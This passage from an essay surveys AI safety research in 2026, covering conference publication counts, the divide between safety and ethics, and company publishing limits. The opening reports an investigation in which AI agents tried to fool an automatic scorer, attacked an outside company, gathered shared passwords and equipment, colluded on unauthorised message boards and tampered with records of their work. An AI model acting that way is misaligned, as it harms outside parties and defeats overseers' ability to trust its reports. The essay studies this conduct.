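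METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early commentators, including Astral Codex Ten, had assumed that the agents were after the answers. The agents believed the scorer would check whether they had reached their answers honestly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, which made much of the agents' effort unnecessary.

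The investigators had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they used AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of it. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, although METR says the report discloses any important removals. The inferred motive is based largely on the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked, which is better evidence than guessing from their actions but may not fully explain why they acted.

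Each side can find support in the report.

| What the investigators found | Reading as a limited failure | Reading as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents wanted to trick the scorer | They were still pursuing the task they had | A test score was enough reason to attack an outside company |
| Some gave up their own chance of success to help the others | They showed no general drive to preserve themselves | Separate agents can quickly form a group with a common aim |
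| They tampered with records of their work | They were rarely trying to deceive people | People rely on the same records |

The calmer reading appeared soon after the incident, in ndurner's post *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*. The post quotes a commentator who called the models "means-misaligned, not ends-misaligned" because they used forbidden means to pursue the goal they had. It also quotes the researcher Herbie Bradley, who says that this kind of reward hacking does not imply instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek resources and resist correction regardless of the goal.

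The investigators' findings make that second point harder to maintain. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that some agents joined to obtain shared equipment or passwords. Omohundro predicted in 2007 that agents would acquire resources in this way for the sake of other goals. The distinction between means and ends is also less reassuring than it seems, because Bostrom's paperclip machine was misaligned only in its means if one takes its instructions literally. However, some agents deliberately ended their own runs for the good of the group, whereas Omohundro's chess robot resists being turned off. The older theory was right that an ordinary goal can lead to extraordinary measures, but it was a poor guide to what these agents would protect.

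Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that the testing itself was "totally normal" and that the models had become powerful enough for failures in testing to reach real systems. He said AI safety was "no longer an academic topic".

The incident doesn't settle the disputed premise, because the agents were pursuing a high score, which their training had rewarded, and nobody has found that they wanted anything else. They may even have learned this conduct. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, a period the investigation didn't cover. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists reward hacking as a common problem in training and warns that persistence, which makes a model useful, can amplify misalignment.

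Developers could try to stop rewarding agents for working together in secret if training had rewarded it. Otherwise, the agents had extended a goal well beyond the situations in which they learned it, which is closer to what Ngo, Yudkowsky and Soares fear. METR has recorded 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved in the worst cases and examine their training data.

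## How far the two have joined by 2026

AI safety researchers now often publish at the same conferences as the people who build the models. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro sorted 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning or AI in general, three cover language processing and three cover AI ethics. The share of accepted papers that were about safety rose from about one in 200 to one in 16 over the period.

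| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Language models may have brought the two fields together, but publicity could also explain the increase, because the statement on extinction came out in May 2023. In 2025, about 94% of the accepted papers were still on other topics.

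### How a language model counted the papers

Silva and Oduro used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to sort papers into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, based only on their titles and abstracts. They instructed it to keep uncertain cases as safety or ethics, and the sorting produced 3,172 safety candidates. A later version of the model then rechecked the candidates, classifying safety as a side note, one of the paper's main goals or its primary goal. Removing the papers in which safety was a side note left 2,182.

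To check the results, Silva and Oduro ran a model from a different family on samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time about which papers to keep at the start, but only 85% of the time about which were side notes. Since most candidates pass that test, two models would often agree by luck. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this, and here the published figures imply a chance agreement of about 72%:

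kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so this is the weakest step in the count. It also affects how large the growth looks. Silva and Oduro report that the share of candidates was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the final share every year. Without the second reading, safety would have grown from roughly 2% of papers to roughly 8%, a fourfold increase instead of a thirteenfold one. The share rose either way, but the thirteenfold figure depends on a very small share in 2020.

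The definition of safety matters even more. Silva and Oduro counted research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. They classified work on the reliability of narrower systems separately. Under their rules, a researcher who studied how to fool image classifiers in 2020 and language models in 2025 would have moved from reliability to AI safety without changing her interests. Some of the growth probably comes from shifts like this.

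Roytburg and Miller, who studied many of the same conferences, used a broader definition of safety that includes robustness and explainability. When Silva and Oduro later classified some of the same papers, they labeled as safety only 27% of the ones Roytburg and Miller had. The two studies' labels matched for 81% of the ethics papers, so people seem to have a much clearer idea of what AI ethics is than of what AI safety is.

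Silva and Oduro set out to learn whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, not how far the two fields have joined. They argue that safety research treats one group's catastrophes as everybody's and other people's as mere bias. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. They acknowledge that part of this result follows from their classification rules, which count most work on social bias in language models as ethics. They therefore also looked at the words each abstract used for racial harm, however the paper was classified, and found safety vocabulary in 3 of 254 papers that focus on race.

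Rapid growth suits the paper's argument that safety has overshadowed ethics. This is not a strong reason to distrust the growth figures, because the paper uses a narrow definition of safety, which kept the safety count down.

### A wider definition

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched much more broadly. They searched two databases for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and added influential papers that the search had missed. They kept 383 papers after reading the results. The search ended in November 2023, before most of the growth shown in the table above.

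The largest group of papers Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed dealt with noise and outliers, such as training data with wrong labels. The smallest dealt with what they called undesirable behaviour. It included the mathematical work on corrigibility and on agents that rewrite their own code, and a few papers about extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of ordinary safety engineering. Making a classifier cope with corrupted inputs resembles reliability work in aviation, and testing an agent in a simulated world resembles using a flight simulator. They worried that presenting the field as a project about extinction would put off people who do this work but don't share that fear.

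The resemblance is real, but it is partly a result of the search. A search for "robust" will find many papers on robustness, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out the forums, where people concerned about extinction did much of their writing. A resemblance also doesn't show that one field grew out of the other. Safety engineers and AI researchers worked on similar problems for decades but learned little from each other.

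If AI safety is defined broadly enough to include work on wrong labels, machine learning researchers have been doing it for as long as they have had data, and the two fields were never very divided. A narrower definition is closer to Norbert Wiener's question about machines that people can't correct in time. By that definition, the two fields have only recently begun to share conferences.

### Merger or takeover

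The safety papers at these conferences look much more like machine learning research than like the older safety theory. Silva and Oduro give the share of each kind of safety research, from which readers can estimate the number of papers.

| Kind of safety research | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how models work | 56% (about 19 papers) | 33% (about 420) |
| Attacking, testing and constraining models | 18% (about 6) | 60% (about 770) |
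| Agent foundations | 17.6% (about 6) | 0.6% (about 8) |

The number of papers on agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal agents, hardly changed. Their share fell sharply because the number of papers on other subjects grew, though Silva and Oduro warn that shares based on so few papers are unstable. These conferences had very little of this theory to begin with, so machine learning did not drive it out. Theorists had mostly published elsewhere, and some are now starting a journal of their own. Still, although the conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, they accepted only about two more on agent foundations.

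The topics that safety researchers now study are better evidence of a takeover. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) make up 72% of the safety papers. All three suit a field that advances by measurement, and 94% of safety papers rely on computer-calculated scores. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers are mainly about scheming, dangerous abilities, biological risk or controlling untrustworthy models, although safety advocates talk about these dangers most in public. More than a third of the abstracts don't describe any harm.

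These numbers somewhat overstate the neglect. Each paper is counted under one main subject, so a paper on detecting signs of deception inside a network may count as interpretability. Silva and Oduro also left out workshops, preprints and company reports, and according to Transformer, some researchers publish mainly on LessWrong.

On this evidence, "takeover" is more accurate than "merger", at least at the conferences. Machine learning researchers took up the questions their methods could answer, mostly left the others alone, and decided what would count as progress. But safety advocates supplied a good part of the agenda. For example, 113 papers are on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people can't easily check, which Amodei and colleagues had put on their list in 2016.

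### The gap between safety and ethics

Safety research moved towards machine learning but stayed separate from AI ethics. Silva and Oduro found 97% of safety papers at the machine learning and language conferences, and only 63 at the three ethics conferences. Ethics researchers published at both kinds of conference. Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213, though the ethics share of accepted papers stayed between 5% and 7% throughout.

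Roytburg and Miller measured the gap by looking at who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, though their data did not yet include the 2025 papers from two of the largest. They kept 6,442 that contained a keyword from either field and that a language model also judged relevant. Each paper then got a score:

safety score = safety keywords ÷ (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

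Roytburg and Miller scored each paper on a scale from 0 (only ethics keywords) to 1 (only safety keywords), and 609 papers, or 9.5%, fell in between. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers, and linked any two who had written together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of the links were between people in the same category.

The 83.1% figure probably overstates the separation. Two people who have only written with each other have the same papers and therefore the same score, so their link always falls within one category. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, but shuffling also breaks this built-in connection, so the comparison can't show how much of the figure comes from it. Also, 51% of these authors had a mixed score, meaning their papers contained keywords from both fields.

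Longer chains of co-authors suggest a milder separation. Chains of up to five co-authorship links connect a safety author to an ethics author in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels are random.

Roytburg and Miller also looked at who connects the two fields, by finding the shortest chains of co-authors between pairs of safety and ethics authors. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% were on 88.1%. Roytburg and Miller concluded that contact between the fields is fragile and depends on a few individuals. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the chains. Most co-authorship networks are connected by a few very prolific people, and only about five percentage points of the result are specific to safety and ethics.

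People who rarely write together may still work on the same problems. In a second study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. One of them labelled every paper with up to three risks, choosing from a combined list for both fields, so that an ethics paper could turn out to be about a safety risk. They found seven areas of overlap:

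- systems that people can't interpret or explain
- wrong assumptions about what a system should do or can do
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- secrecy about training data
- data that changes after training
- malicious use

Safety researchers tend to ask whether a system still works when its data changes, while ethics researchers tend to ask whether it is still fair. Ethics researchers often want automated systems to give people reasons they can act on, while safety researchers want to understand a network well enough to monitor and control it. A tool that reliably showed why a network made a decision could help both groups.

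Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a program to compare the wording of the two sets of papers year by year, and found that the safety papers have come to read more like the ethics papers. This could be a sign of convergence, but they point out that it could also come from researchers using the same AI tools to polish their prose.

The choice of methods also keeps the fields apart, and cost influences that choice. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers worked with other disciplines less often than governance or social researchers did, and they saw less advantage in studies with human participants than social researchers did. One interviewee had to give up a $300,000 study of how people and AI work together after losing a grant. Another estimated that a purely computational paper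 costs less than $1,000. This difference probably helps explain why only about 1% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's study involved human participants.

Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference intended to bring safety and ethics together. The technical researchers in their sample are therefore probably more open to other disciplines than most technical researchers, but they still collaborated the least.

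### Companies and universities

A newer division separates researchers who have access to the best models from those who don't. Less than a decade ago, a university could have afforded to train a language model with a handful of graphics processors. By 2025, according to Transformer, training a leading model took more than 100,000 processors and hundreds of millions of dollars. Universities can't match AI companies' pay either. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

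Access matters for safety because some failures appear only in very capable systems. No university could have observed the attack on Hugging Face from the inside, and even the outside investigators needed OpenAI's permission. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. They may overestimate the advantage, since some company employees report having little more access than academics. Universities can also study open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. Silva and Oduro used such models to sort their papers.

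University researchers have more freedom to publish than researchers at AI companies. Transformer reports that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what their staff could publish around 2022, as they turned research into products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for anything unflattering. He said that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than quality, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to be approved for publication. Another complaint was that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its drawbacks.

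This is anonymous testimony about one company, but other employees have complained publicly. In a June 2024 letter, current and former staff said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about AI's risks (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*).

Companies do publish embarrassing results, such as Anthropic's on sabotage by its own model and OpenAI's on the Hugging Face attack, but readers can't tell what the review process suppresses. A policy manager at a non-profit, interviewed by Bo and colleagues, was troubled that so much of the evidence comes from businesses with a reason to make their models look robust, and that people trust it because these companies employ the best scientists.

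Some researchers have joined non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, hoping to work faster than they could at a university and more freely than they could at a company. But these non-profits depend on a small group of donors, the best known of which is Coefficient Giving. The AI publication Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder.

Many people who worry about controlling AI now work for the same few companies as the people who build the models. This has brought the two groups closer but has moved part of safety research out of public view. A doctoral student can do a lot of research on an open model, but she may have to rely on a company's own account of how its newest model behaves.

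### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, all at companies building the most advanced models. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them.

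*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an open letter whose signatories say that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

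The employees wanted the option of a pause, with somebody outside the companies to check that everyone kept to it. Without that check, a company that slowed down might only lose ground to its rivals. They were not yet asking anyone to slow down, although CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported it that way. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". After the attack, OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development so that society had time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

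The letter is good evidence that talking about losing control of AI no longer ends careers at these companies. Krueger remembers researchers who were afraid to mention extinction, and as late as 2024 company staff were asking for protection from retaliation, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Some caution remains. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, had not given their names, according to a copy of the public list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*.

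It is much weaker evidence about what most AI researchers believe. thezvi quotes a rough tally by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About 4% of the staff had signed. The share among researchers may well be higher, because companies also employ salespeople and lawyers, and thezvi thinks that senior people signed more often than others. People who didn't sign may have disagreed or just been busy. The share was highest at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed, so the differences between companies may reflect how safe people felt signing as much as what they believed. The count left out university researchers, while the big surveys of AI researchers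 probably under-represent company staff.

The letter's wording also makes the signatures harder to interpret. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter was "softpedaling", and said that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, somebody would close it immediately. He pointed out that "emerging risks" could mean models that break out of a test or machines that replace humanity. thezvi, who supports the letter, agrees that it is ambiguous but thinks its drafters were right to make it so, because people could then sign without agreeing on how bad the danger is. The signatures therefore show how many employees wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown, but not how many share the fears that Soares and Yudkowsky have written about.
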